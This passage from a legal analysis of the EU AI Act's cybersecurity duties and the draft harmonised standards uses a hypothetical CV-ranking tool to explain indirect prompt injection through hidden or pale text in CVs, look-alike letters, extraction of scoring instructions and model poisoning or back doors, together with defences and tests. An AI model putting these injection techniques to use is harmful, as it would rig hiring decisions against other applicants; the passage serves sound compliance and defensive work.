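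Recital 76 complicates this a little because it refers to "malicious" third parties, while the article refers to "unauthorised" ones. A job seeker who wants an interview may not feel malicious. But a recital only helps to interpret an article and cannot narrow it, and an applicant who plants text that recruiters can't see is at least trying to deceive them. Openly copying phrases from the job advertisement is different, because recruiters can see them. People did this long before AI, and it would be hard to describe as a cyberattack.

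Even if a court disagreed about the hidden text, the provider would still have to deal with it under Article 9(2)(a). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this provision covers foreseeable risks that arise when a system is used as intended, and an employer who runs a doctored CV through the tool is using it as intended.

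The clearer gap in paragraph 5 concerns insiders. A recruiter who types extra instructions into the tool to help a friend is an authorised user working for the deployer, and probably not a third party. The Act's rules on "reasonably foreseeable misuse" matter more in this case. The term means use that departs from the intended purpose but can result from foreseeable human behaviour, and Article 9(2)(b) requires the provider to evaluate the risks of such misuse.

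### Does the duty attach to the model or the whole system?

The company that sells the ranking tool can't repair the language model inside it, because another firm built and trained that model. So whether the company can comply may depend on exactly what has to be secure.

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says the security requirement applies to the AI system as a whole, so the model and other components don't have to meet it on their own. A provider should start with a security risk assessment that takes the system's design into account, then combine proven cybersecurity practices with controls specific to AI. The report acknowledges that methods for securing models have limits, but a system with a vulnerable model can still comply if other measures effectively reduce the risk. The company behind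 the ranking tool could rely on its text filter, its checks on scores and the recruiter's review, and would not have to show that the language model itself ignores every hidden instruction.

The report also warns that such compensation may not always be possible, and that compliance may not be feasible for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies.

The Joint Research Centre was working from the Commission's 2021 proposal, and the legislators later changed the paragraph. The proposal required measures only to "prevent and control for" attacks, and the final text adds detecting, responding to and resolving them. It also adds model poisoning and confidentiality attacks, and includes "outputs" in the list of things an attacker might alter. Elsewhere in the Act, the legislators added separate duties for makers of general-purpose AI models, including cybersecurity duties for the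 most powerful models.

The final Article 15 still places the duty on "high-risk AI systems", so the report's main conclusion holds. If anything, the new tasks support it, since a provider mostly detects and responds to attacks with software and staff outside the model. But the article now also covers model poisoning, so a provider can't ignore where its components come from. Nolte and colleagues also distinguish the system from the model, and the difference matters for evidence. If a supplier reports that its language model resisted 95% of injected instructions, that result describes one component tested with somebody else's prompts, and doesn't show how often a doctored CV moves a candidate up the employer's list.

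### How much resilience is enough?

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity but doesn't define "appropriate". Other provisions partly do. Paragraph 5 says the technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks, and Article 8 adds the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". "Generally acknowledged" suggests methods that specialists widely accept, so a provider needn't adopt every newly published defence. But once most makers of recruitment software strip invisible text from CVs, a company that doesn't will struggle to show that its security is appropriate.

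Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Read literally, Article 15 would require the company to do everything possible about errors caused by coffee stains, but only what is appropriate about attackers. Nolte and colleagues also examine this mismatch.

The drafting history suggests a way to resolve this. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes the proposal, under which systems "shall be resilient" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. No system can be resilient to all of them, so the words "as possible" seem to have been added to make the requirement achievable. On that reading, paragraph 1 sets the same appropriate level for robustness and cybersecurity. For feedback loops, however, similar wording made the rule stricter. The proposal asked only for "appropriate mitigation measures", but the final text requires providers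 to eliminate or reduce the risk "as far as possible".

The phrase "where appropriate" in paragraph 5 also lets a provider leave out measures against threats that don't arise. For example, a company that trains no models doesn't need defences against the poisoning of its own training data. Reading the phrase as permission to ignore a relevant threat because the defence is expensive would be risky. A company that leaves out a measure for either reason should write down why.

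### Acceptable risk and the cost of reducing it

Article 9 comes closest to setting a test. Risks must be reduced as far as technically feasible, and the residual risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

Suppose 10,000 people a year apply through the ranking tool, one in a hundred hides an instruction, and the filter misses 5% of those. Five applicants a year would gain an unfair advantage, and perhaps as many others would lose an interview they deserved. Some people would accept that from a recruitment tool, but hardly anyone would accept five wrong cuts a year from a surgical robot. The filter's failure rate could be the same in both cases, so the rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

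*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal article, proposes interpreting all these terms through proportionality and ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a principle from safety regulation. ALARP sorts risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are intolerable whatever the benefit, and those in the bottom band are too small to require action. An operator must keep reducing risks in the middle band until the burden of any further step would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The article places the practices that the Act bans in the top band and high-risk systems in the middle one.

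For the ranking tool, the company has to build a filter for invisible text, because that takes an engineer a few days and stops the crudest attacks. It doesn't have to require two people to read every CV from start to finish, because that would make the tool pointless, even though it would stop nearly all attacks. A risk that was once acceptable can become unacceptable when a better defence becomes cheap and well known.

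The text gives this reading decent support. Article 9(4) refers to "an appropriate balance" in implementing risk measures, and Article 9(3) covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Recital 64 calls for measures that are "proportionate and effective". An interpretation that ignored cost altogether would require a twelve-person company to adopt every physically possible defence.

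But Article 9(5) says "technically feasible", which is not the same as "reasonably practicable". The company could send every CV through a second model from a different supplier and compare the scores, which is feasible but might double its computing bill. ALARP lets the company weigh that bill against the benefit. It is much less clear that the wording of Article 9(5) alone does. Authorities will probably take cost into account somehow, but a provider that rejects a workable defence only because it is expensive has a weak case, particularly if competitors can afford it.

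The two approaches differ most when nobody knows how to remove a risk, as with language models that can't reliably separate instructions from data. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* suggests that a provider might defend such a risk as acceptable until a solution appears, but the Joint Research Centre warns that some systems may be unable to comply. The structure of Article 9 favours the Centre's warning, because a provider must both reduce a risk as far as feasible and ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable. The paper also concludes, at least in principle, that a system should stay off the market if state-of-the-art measures leave its risk unacceptable.

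### Does the provider set its own bar?

ALARP helps a company decide which defences to add. It is much less helpful for deciding how much unfairness to job applicants is tolerable, because there is no agreed way to value a lost interview. The legal article acknowledges that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for such harms and that the question requires political and ethical judgement. Under the Act, the company selling the tool makes that judgement first.

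The main complaint about Article 15 is that it sets general objectives without parameters, metrics or thresholds of acceptability. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) makes this objection and warns that it is uncertain how much detail the coming standards will add. Attempts to make the article practical run into the same problem. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with software developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist for recruitment systems that, like the ranking tool, are built on bought-in language models. Their questions on Article 15 leave the provider to set its own thresholds.

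A company could decide that its recruitment tool is secure enough if no more than one doctored CV in five changes the ranking. It could then pass its own test and sign the declaration of conformity. Another company might set the limit at one in a hundred. Both would describe their level of cybersecurity as appropriate, and no outsider has to compare the two levels before sale for this kind of tool.

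In the legislators' defence, a single figure could hardly suit surgical robots, exam-marking software and border control, and any figure written into the law in 2024 might be out of date by now. The European Commission could still narrow the range of defensible answers. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which cover only which systems are high-risk, the Commission announces further guidelines to help providers comply with the requirements for these systems.

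The provider's own judgement of what is "appropriate" isn't final either. The word is a legal term, and a market surveillance authority or a court can decide that a company has misapplied it. They can compare the company's tool with the state of the art. If the tool let through one doctored CV in five, for example, the company would have to explain to an inspector why a competitor's similar tool, sold at a similar price, let through only one in a hundred.

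## How are the harmonised standards being made, and how far have they got?

A harmonised standard on cybersecurity could spare the company that argument with the inspector, but nobody can rely on one yet. Two private organisations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering), are writing it along with the other standards for high-risk systems. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. Experts join it through their national standards bodies and work in five groups, one of which deals with cybersecurity.

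### From request to legal effect

A standard for the AI Act normally goes through these steps:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, which they can accept or refuse.
2. A working group in JTC 21 writes a draft. Its number starts with "prEN", which becomes "EN" on publication.
3. The Commission looks at the draft and comments on it.
4. In the public enquiry, national standards bodies vote on the draft and send in comments. Anyone can comment through them.
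5. The working group revises the draft, and the national bodies hold a final vote.
6. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
7. The Commission assesses it against the Act and the request.
8. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal.

A standard has legal effect only after the last step, when the European Commission cites it. Until then, following the standard gives no presumption of conformity, as the Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the EU's Ombudsman. After citation, it is up to the authority to disprove conformity, according to the Commission's answers to common questions about the standards.

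The assessment in step 7 could be difficult for a security standard to pass. Officials from the AI Office, with help from the Joint Research Centre, will assess it against a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The checklist requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to contain reproducible tests that demonstrate compliance objectively. If a standard let each provider decide how many doctored CVs may get through, a reviewer could reasonably call that an arbitrary choice, but no single figure would suit every high-risk system.

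The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it says it has no power to interfere in the technical content as long as the standard fits the law. Even after a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What the Commission asked for

The Commission sent its first request, M/593, in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. In June 2025 it replaced this with M/613 to match the final law and set a new deadline. The second request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (European Commission, 2025), covers the same ten areas as the first, with robustness and cybersecurity as separate items.

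The annex gives very little detail on robustness or cybersecurity. The robustness specifications are to "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 15(4). The cybersecurity specifications are to do the same for Article 15(5), and must take due account of the essential requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act. The annex doesn't name any attacks beyond those in the AI Act, or set a test or a threshold. It is more specific on accuracy, where the standards are to make providers select, declare and reliably measure their metrics.

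Article 15 is vague partly because standards are supposed to supply the detail, but the request mostly refers the people writing those standards back to Article 15.

The general part of the annex requires every standard to include, where applicable, testing methods and objectively verifiable criteria. It also requires CEN and CENELEC to keep the standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity coherent with one another, and to take account of work by ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, especially on security.

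In the annex, the Commission also defines "state of the art", the benchmark in Article 8, as good practice based on consolidated findings. This doesn't necessarily include research that is still experimental.

Each standard must contain an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to the articles of the Act and lists any relevant requirements it leaves out. The company should probably read this annex first. If the cybersecurity standard did not cover confidentiality attacks, for example, the company would have to show for itself that it meets the Act's requirements on them.

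The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to cover technical documentation (Article 11) in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management, and did not request a separate standard for it. The quality management standard therefore matters for the documentation, even though it is mainly about how a company organises its work.

ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on how organisations should manage AI, could not be used as the harmonised standard for quality management. The Commission examined it and concluded that its objectives and its definition of "risk" differ from the Act's, so a certificate for it would not be enough. CEN and CENELEC have still considered adopting it as a European standard, but not as a harmonised one.

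### Two missed deadlines and a shortcut

CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, April 2025. They had already reported significant delays in September 2024. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

The new request, dated 23 June 2025, gave them about ten weeks, until 31 August, to finish the standards. It also gave them two months to update their work programme, so the update was due only about a week before the standards. The deadline for the standards was hardly realistic, and they missed it too.

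In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on what they called exceptional measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would give final comments on each draft before it went to public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the draft could skip the final vote. The boards wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

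A small group may miss mistakes that a larger one would catch. The standards bodies reply that every draft still goes through a public enquiry, and that they consulted consumer, union, environmental and small-business organisations before deciding.

Skipping the vote can also let known flaws into the published standard. If a draft passes its enquiry and goes straight to publication, JTC 21 will deal with the comments in the next version. Suppose a national expert points out that a test for hidden instructions uses only white text and would miss tiny letters. If enough countries vote for the draft at the enquiry anyway, the weak test goes into the published standard, and companies can follow it until a new edition appears. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard, but that would mean more delay.

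### The first standard to be published

The first of these drafts to reach an enquiry, prEN 18286 on quality management, showed that approval isn't automatic. Every provider of a high-risk system needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for work such as design, testing and dealing with incidents.

The enquiry closed at the end of January 2026. The draft failed both tests for approval, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes with a JTC 21 task group. Too few national bodies voted for it, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments. The editor proposed a response to each, and the experts planned to discuss the disputed ones at a five-day meeting in London in early March.

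If a few more countries had voted yes, the committee would presumably have left most of those comments for the next edition. The failed vote caused a delay, but it meant the committee had to deal with the objections first.

CEN and CENELEC later published the standard as EN 18286:2026, but sources give different dates. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal, Portail Qualité, is dated July 2026 and already lists the standard as published. The European Parliament's timeline gives October 2026. National bodies may have had access to the text before its formal publication, or someone may have updated the Luxembourg sheet without changing its date. Either way, the standard was out by 21 October 2026, when Parliament's research service last revised the timeline.

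Publication is only step 6, and the Commission starts its formal assessment after that. The timeline lists EN 18286 as published but shows no citation in the Official Journal. Until the Commission cites the standard, a provider can use it only as a guide. Even after citation, it will cover the company's procedures for testing the ranking tool, not how well the tool resists hidden instructions.

### Where the security standards stand

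The table combines the February newsletter, the Luxembourg sheet and the October timeline. All the drafts in it were still unpublished on 21 October 2026.

| Standard | Subject | Use for the ranking tool's security file | Latest dated status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Procedures for testing, incidents and documentation | Failed its enquiry in January 2026; published by October 2026 |
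| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Deciding which attacks matter and how much risk is acceptable | Draft finished in December 2025 and sent to the Commission before the enquiry; still a draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Defences against the attacks in Article 15(5) | Enquiry closed in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Records that could reveal an attack | Still a draft in July 2026 |
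| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | What the employer learns about the tool's weaknesses | Still a draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | What a recruiter can notice and correct | Still a draft in July 2026 |

Older descriptions of prEN 18229 can mislead because its parts have changed. In February 2026 it had two parts, and the second covered accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 has since split up the drafts, and none of the three parts on the July list is about robustness.

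If the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, won approval in its enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without another vote. If it failed, as the quality management draft prEN 18286 did, the committee would have to revise it first. The quality management standard took between six and nine months to get from the end of its enquiry to publication. At that pace, if prEN 18282 failed in July 2026, it would be published between January and April 2027, after the target date.

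The Commission would then need time to assess the standard, and its published account of the process gives no deadline for that. Providers also need time to run the tests and write up the results before December 2027. If a standard appears in the Official Journal in the autumn of 2027, a large company with a compliance department might finish in time, but a twelve-person company would probably have designed its tests by then.

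The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027. If important drafts are unfinished by then, the Commission would presumably have to extend or replace the request, as it did in 2025.

### If the standards come too late

The Commission can adopt common specifications as a fallback under Article 41 of the Act. These are technical requirements that it issues itself, and they also give a presumption of conformity. For the ranking tool, a common specification on cybersecurity would have much the same effect as a cited standard.

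In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning to adopt common specifications. It preferred to support JTC 21, and said it might issue guidance to fill gaps left by the delay. It would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards did not satisfy the Act. It acknowledged that any alternative has to be available by the time the duties start.

The Commission understandably prefers standards, because it wants specifications that reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and other groups, which its own officials would have trouble producing quickly. Guidance is a weaker substitute. The Commission can use it to explain what it considers a reasonable defence against hidden text, but following it doesn't give the company a presumption of conformity. If the Commission waits for a finished cybersecurity standard and then decides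 it isn't good enough, little time may remain to write a common specification.

### Who writes the standards?

Authorities and courts may end up treating these standards almost like law, so it matters who writes them and whether outsiders can follow the work. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that researches lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The group argued that large technology companies dominated the committee and that the Commission had done too little to make the process open.

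It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents. It also wanted consultants to name the clients they represent, and a better balance of interests on the committee. In September, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked to inspect Commission documents (Anjinho, 2025).

The drafting is confidential. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the organisations that take part. Their code of conduct also bars experts from disclosing another participant's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. If an expert employed by a recruitment-software company persuaded the cybersecurity group to drop a test for hidden text, job applicants would probably never find out.

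The best evidence on JTC 21's membership is a survey that its inclusiveness task group ran in spring 2025, which 146 of 195 eligible participants answered. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

This is not very strong evidence against the claim that industry dominates. The newsletter warns that the replies may not be representative. If 74 people, just over half of those who replied, belonged to these groups and all 49 who didn't reply worked in industry, the groups' true share would be about 38%. That is an extreme assumption, but the survey can't rule it out. The "independents" could also include consultants whose clients aren't publicly known. And a headcount doesn't show who has time to write a draft or attend every meeting.

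The Commission defends industry's role on the grounds that technical standards need people who know the technology, and that companies will be the main users. It also points out that other interests are well placed in the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk and quality management. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. ANEC, a consumer organisation, has experts in every working group, so consumers have some representation on cybersecurity.

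The EU pays for much of this. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year in operating grants, and ETUC €366,000, for work on standards of all kinds. The Commission acknowledges that these organisations still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a shortage of people with the right skills.

The Commission had seven officials registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21. Five worked in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. Only one came from the unit for cybersecurity and digital privacy, and the Commission describes that official as less actively involved.

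### Who may read them?

CEN and CENELEC hold copyright in the finished standards, and their members sell them. Companies that want to follow a standard normally have to buy it, as do researchers and trade unions that want to check whether it protects people.

The EU's Court of Justice has weakened this model. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how the standards bodies write them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), it ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the harmonised standards that two organisations had requested. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, so once it cites a cybersecurity standard, a job applicant should be able to request a copy from it.

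The Commission thinks the ruling does not extend to drafts or the minutes behind them, because a draft has no legal effect and so neither is part of EU law. It also argues that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission's reading of the case law is therefore possible, but the Court has not confirmed it.

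The commercial argument is fairly strong for drafts, because a free draft close to the final text could reduce sales of the standard. It is much weaker for a list of experts and their employers, because publishing that list is unlikely to affect sales.

The Commission also objected to applying the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would exclude companies that sell AI systems, and with them much of the expertise. This is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but it doesn't explain why an expert couldn't stay on the committee and disclose an employer or client.

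The Commission says it doesn't have this information to publish. Some of its officials can log in to the committee's online platform, but the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

CEN and CENELEC responded that they had done more to inform the public than was usual for other standards. They pointed to a website, a LinkedIn group, the inclusiveness newsletter, with about 500 subscribers, and the public enquiry. These help outsiders learn what the committee is working on, and the enquiry lets them object. But someone who first sees a draft at the enquiry can't tell which stricter tests the experts considered and rejected.

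The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. Her office published the request two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

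The decision undercuts Corporate Europe Observatory's charge that the Commission neglected its duties, but supports the group's view that the process should be more transparent. The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to follow her suggestions, and they come late for drafts that were supposed to be finished by the end of the year.

The Commission has proposed a law to replace the 2012 regulation on European standards. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, an article for the open-source policy group OpenForum Europe, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal and lists new rules on transparency, inclusivity and common specifications among its main elements. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the law, so the first AI standards will probably be finished under the 2012 regulation.

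## What does the draft cybersecurity standard ask a provider to test and record?

CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282 (*Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*), went to public enquiry in May 2026. It is meant to help providers meet Article 15(5), the paragraph on attacks. The catalogue entry lists a publication date of 12 January 2027, slightly later than the end-of-2026 target.

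The only free part of the draft is a public sample containing the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and some of the definitions. It stops before the first requirement. The full text costs at least €149.80 in the German edition, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from Germany's national standards body, DIN. The sample shows which subjects a provider has to deal with, and in what order, but not how much the draft requires on each. For example, the testing clause has a heading called "Acceptance criteria", but the sample doesn't show whether a tool that lets through one doctored CV in five would pass.

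The draft covers only security problems specific to AI. Conventional cybersecurity, the protection of ordinary software, networks and hardware, still applies but is outside its scope. *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, the project proposal published by the British standards body BSI, quotes an early, broader version of the Commission's request that also covered the underlying IT infrastructure. If someone steals an administrator's password and rewrites the ranking tool's scoring instructions, the company will need other standards to show that its login was secure enough.

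### From circumstances to risks

Clause 5 sets out a framework connecting threats, vulnerabilities and measures. The next four clauses cover the provider's analysis of its own system.

Clause 6 covers circumstances and assets. In the draft, a system's environment is its long-term surroundings, while its circumstances are short-term conditions that affect the risk. The ranking tool's environment includes the employer's upload page and HR software. One possible circumstance is that a job advertisement brings in 3,000 CVs over a weekend, so recruiters read only the first few. Assets are what is worth protecting, such as the model and the scoring instructions. Annex D lists assets specific to AI. It is the only annex the drafters label "normative", which means it forms part of the requirements.

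Clause 7 covers vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses, and clause 8 covers threats, which could exploit them. For example, the language model is vulnerable because it can't separate the company's instructions from the text of a CV, and an applicant who hides a line of white text is a threat. Both clauses include a section that links vulnerabilities, threats and measures, so the provider presumably has to show which measure addresses which vulnerability.

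Under clause 9, the provider determines which risks are relevant. The draft defines risk in two ways that don't quite match. The first definition, from the AI Act, is the probability of harm combined with its severity. The second, from the Cyber Resilience Act, is about loss or disruption from a security incident, and a note to it refers to harm to an organisation.

If a hidden line lifts a weak candidate into the top five, the company that sells the tool loses very little, but a better candidate misses out on an interview. The draft's introduction mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the drafters evidently didn't intend to leave this person out. But a security team working from the note alone could rate the attack as trivial, so the company would do well to record at this step who is harmed.

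### Definitions that go further than the Act

Several of the draft's definitions cover points that Article 15 leaves open. The most useful one for the ranking tool is prompt injection, which the Act doesn't name. In a direct injection, the attacker puts instructions in the system's input. In an indirect injection, the attacker embeds them in data that the system processes later, such as documents, which are one of the draft's examples. The hidden line in the CV is a clear case of indirect injection.

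The definition of an adversarial example fits the hidden line less well. It requires "a small perturbation" of a normal input, such as noise added to a picture, and a whole sentence of instructions is arguably more than that. The draft's definition of model evasion is broader and covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on specific inputs. The measures clause puts adversarial attacks and model evasion under one heading, so the hidden line probably belongs there either way.

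The draft also defines both kinds of poisoning more broadly than the Act does. Its definition of data poisoning also includes tampering with data that the system uses or looks up while running. If the ranking tool checks qualifications against an online list that outsiders can edit, a false entry in that list would count. Model poisoning covers manipulation of a model's parameters or architecture in general, so it would include a back door in a finished model that the company buys. The Act's wording may not cover such a back door.

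The draft defines a measure as a technical or organisational action, whereas Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions. Under the draft's definition, having a recruiter read the top twenty CVs in full is a security measure, and so is the text filter.

Two of the draft's definitions are less helpful. The definition of "cybersecurity for AI systems" refers to "malicious" third parties, as Recital 76 does, but the introduction uses "unauthorized", the word in Article 15, so it's unclear whether a job seeker counts as an attacker. The draft also defines a "model flaw" as a weakness "that is exploited" to compromise the system, but a note adds that flaws exist independently of attacks, so it's unclear whether a company has to deal with a flaw that nobody has exploited. A cautious company would, since the purpose of looking for weaknesses is to find them before an applicant does.

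### Five threats and five tasks

Clause 10, the longest part of the draft at about twelve pages, covers each of the five threats named in Article 15 under the same five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The sample includes the definitions of two of these. Detecting means identifying an attack or attempted attack, and controlling means limiting, containing or managing its consequences over time.

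The table shows what the combinations might look like for the ranking tool. All the entries are invented, and the draft may require something different.

| Threat | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Restrict who can edit the list of qualifications | Flag sudden changes to the list | Stop using the list | Restore a clean copy | Limit how much one qualification can add to a score |
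| Model poisoning | Buy only from suppliers that document how they built the model | Score the same 200 CVs after every update and compare | Return to the previous version | Obtain a clean model | Have a recruiter check a sample of rejected CVs |
| Adversarial examples or evasion | Convert look-alike letters to ordinary ones | Flag CVs that mix alphabets | Withhold the score | Correct the filter and rescore | Have a recruiter read the top CVs in full |
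| Confidentiality attacks | Keep secrets out of the model's instructions | Watch for accounts that upload thousands of near-identical CVs | Suspend the account | Replace the leaked instructions | Limit the number of uploads per account |
| Model flaws | Check whether length alone raises a score | Track scores against CV length | Warn recruiters | Change the instructions or the model | Shorten long CVs before scoring |

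A grid like this makes it hard to overlook a whole category. A company that thinks of security as keeping attackers out will fill in the "prevent" column and then notice that it has no plan for what to do if the filter fails. The scope includes the Act's phrase "where appropriate", so a provider presumably doesn't need 25 separate defences. One measure can also address several threats, as the recruiter's checks do here.

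The clause has a sixth heading, for threats related to generative AI models, including large language models, but it doesn't have the five tasks as sub-headings. The text beneath it may refer back to the grid or work in some other way. For now, the company behind the ranking tool would be wise to apply the five tasks to hidden instructions, since Article 15(5) requires them for evasion.

### The kinds of testing

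Clause 11 has separate headings for these kinds of tests, here with invented examples for the ranking tool:

- Poisoning resistance testing: the company adds false entries to a copy of the qualifications list and checks whether the ranking changes.
- Adversarial testing: it hides instructions in ordinary CVs and compares each score with the score of a clean copy.
- Confidentiality testing: a tester with a normal employer's account tries to make the tool reveal its scoring instructions.
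- Model or algorithm exploitation testing: a tester looks for quirks in the scoring, such as a preference for long CVs, that an applicant could use.
- Composite and red-team testing: a tester combines attacks, for instance by extracting the scoring instructions first and then writing a hidden line that imitates them.

The draft standard goes further than the checklist by Buscemi and colleagues, which has no specific activity for poisoning or for attacks on confidential information. A provider that follows the standard will have to test its security measures as well as list them.

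The draft standard covers adversarial testing in the most detail, with separate sections on choosing the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and the attacker's knowledge. That knowledge can change a result completely. Suppose the tool's filter removes white text. An applicant who copies a hidden line from a website will probably fail, but a CV-writing service that has worked out how the filter operates will use very pale grey text instead and may succeed nearly every time. A success rate is therefore difficult to interpret unless the provider also records what the attackers knew.

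The clause also covers life cycle triggers (the events that call for testing) and ends with acceptance criteria. All of this fills less than four pages, which leaves little room for detailed test procedures. A provider will therefore probably have to decide how many doctored CVs to use and how to write them.

### The records, with a worked example

Clause 12 covers documentation, and most of its headings follow the order of the earlier clauses. A provider documents the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and then the technical measures and testing under a single heading, which avoids the split in Annex IV between security measures and test results. The last heading covers the instructions for use.

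The table shows two versions of such a record for the ranking tool. Every entry is invented, and none comes from the text of clause 12.

| Heading | Weak entry | Stronger entry |
|---|---|---|
| 12.2 Circumstances | "The tool ranks job applicants for employers." | "Anyone can upload a CV without an account. Recruiters often read only the twenty highest-ranked CVs out of several hundred." |
| 12.3 Vulnerabilities | "Language models have known weaknesses." | "The model receives our instructions and the CV together and cannot reliably tell them apart. Our text extractor also passes on words that are invisible on the page." |
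| 12.4 Threats | "Hackers may attack the system." | "An applicant with no technical skill can paste a hidden instruction into a CV. A CV-writing service could try many wordings through a trial account and sell the one that works." |
| 12.5 Risks | "The risk is low." | "We found hidden instructions in 50 of 5,000 past CVs, so we expect about 100 among 10,000 applicants a year. With the filter, about one should succeed, against a limit of two that management set before testing." |
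| 12.6 Measures and testing | "The tool removes hidden text and passed our security tests." | "With the filter on, 4 of 400 hidden instructions in text files still raised a score by more than five points (limit: 8). In image files 18 of 200 did (limit: 4), so the tool no longer scores image files." |
| 12.7 Instructions for use | "Keep your software up to date and use the tool securely." | "In our tests, about one in a hundred hidden instructions in text files still raised a score. Before you reject anyone, compare the extracted text of the top twenty CVs with the original pages." |

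Most of the weak entries are true, but they would be equally true of almost any recruitment tool, so an inspector can't check them against this one. The stronger entries contain claims that could be wrong. An inspector could upload an image file and see whether the tool refuses to score it, or ask for the 5,000 old CVs.

The stronger entries also depend on one another, and a reader can trace how a change to one affects the others. The risk estimate of one successful attack a year uses the 1% success rate from the tests, and that rate applies only because the company stopped scoring image files. If the company started scoring them again, the risk entry would no longer be correct.

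The better version still has weaknesses. It omits the tester's name, the date, and what the simulated attackers knew about the filter. The estimate also assumes that real applicants will be no more inventive than the company's testers. The past CVs can only reveal the hidden instructions that somebody found.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

In the example, the company's management set the limit of two successful attacks a year. The cybersecurity draft provides methods for finding AI-specific security risks, but doesn't set up its own risk management system. The provider can feed the risks it finds into its general risk management, which another draft covers. That draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, also went to enquiry in May 2026.

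Judging by the two contents lists, the drafts would work together roughly like this:

1. The company uses the cybersecurity draft to identify the attack with hidden text and estimate the risk.
2. It compares the estimate with the limits it has set under the risk management draft.
3. If the risk is too high, it chooses defences from clause 10 of the cybersecurity draft and tests them under clause 11.
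4. It returns to the risk management draft to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for this attack and for the whole system.

The risk management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't specify acceptable levels. It puts the policy for setting these criteria under management responsibilities, which suggests that the engineer who built the filter shouldn't decide how often it may fail. Its annexes on fundamental rights and on the evidence behind the criteria are informative, meaning that they explain but contain no requirements.

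The annex on fundamental rights may be the most useful part for the ranking tool. Its section on setting criteria for interference with those rights could help the company set a limit on unfairly lost interviews.

The formal connection between the cybersecurity and risk management drafts is weak. A standard can make another one compulsory by listing it as a normative reference. The cybersecurity draft lists none, and the risk management draft lists only prEN 18229-1, the standard on logging, under an older and broader title. A company could therefore follow the cybersecurity draft and manage its risks by some other method, even though the introduction recommends using the AI Act standards together.

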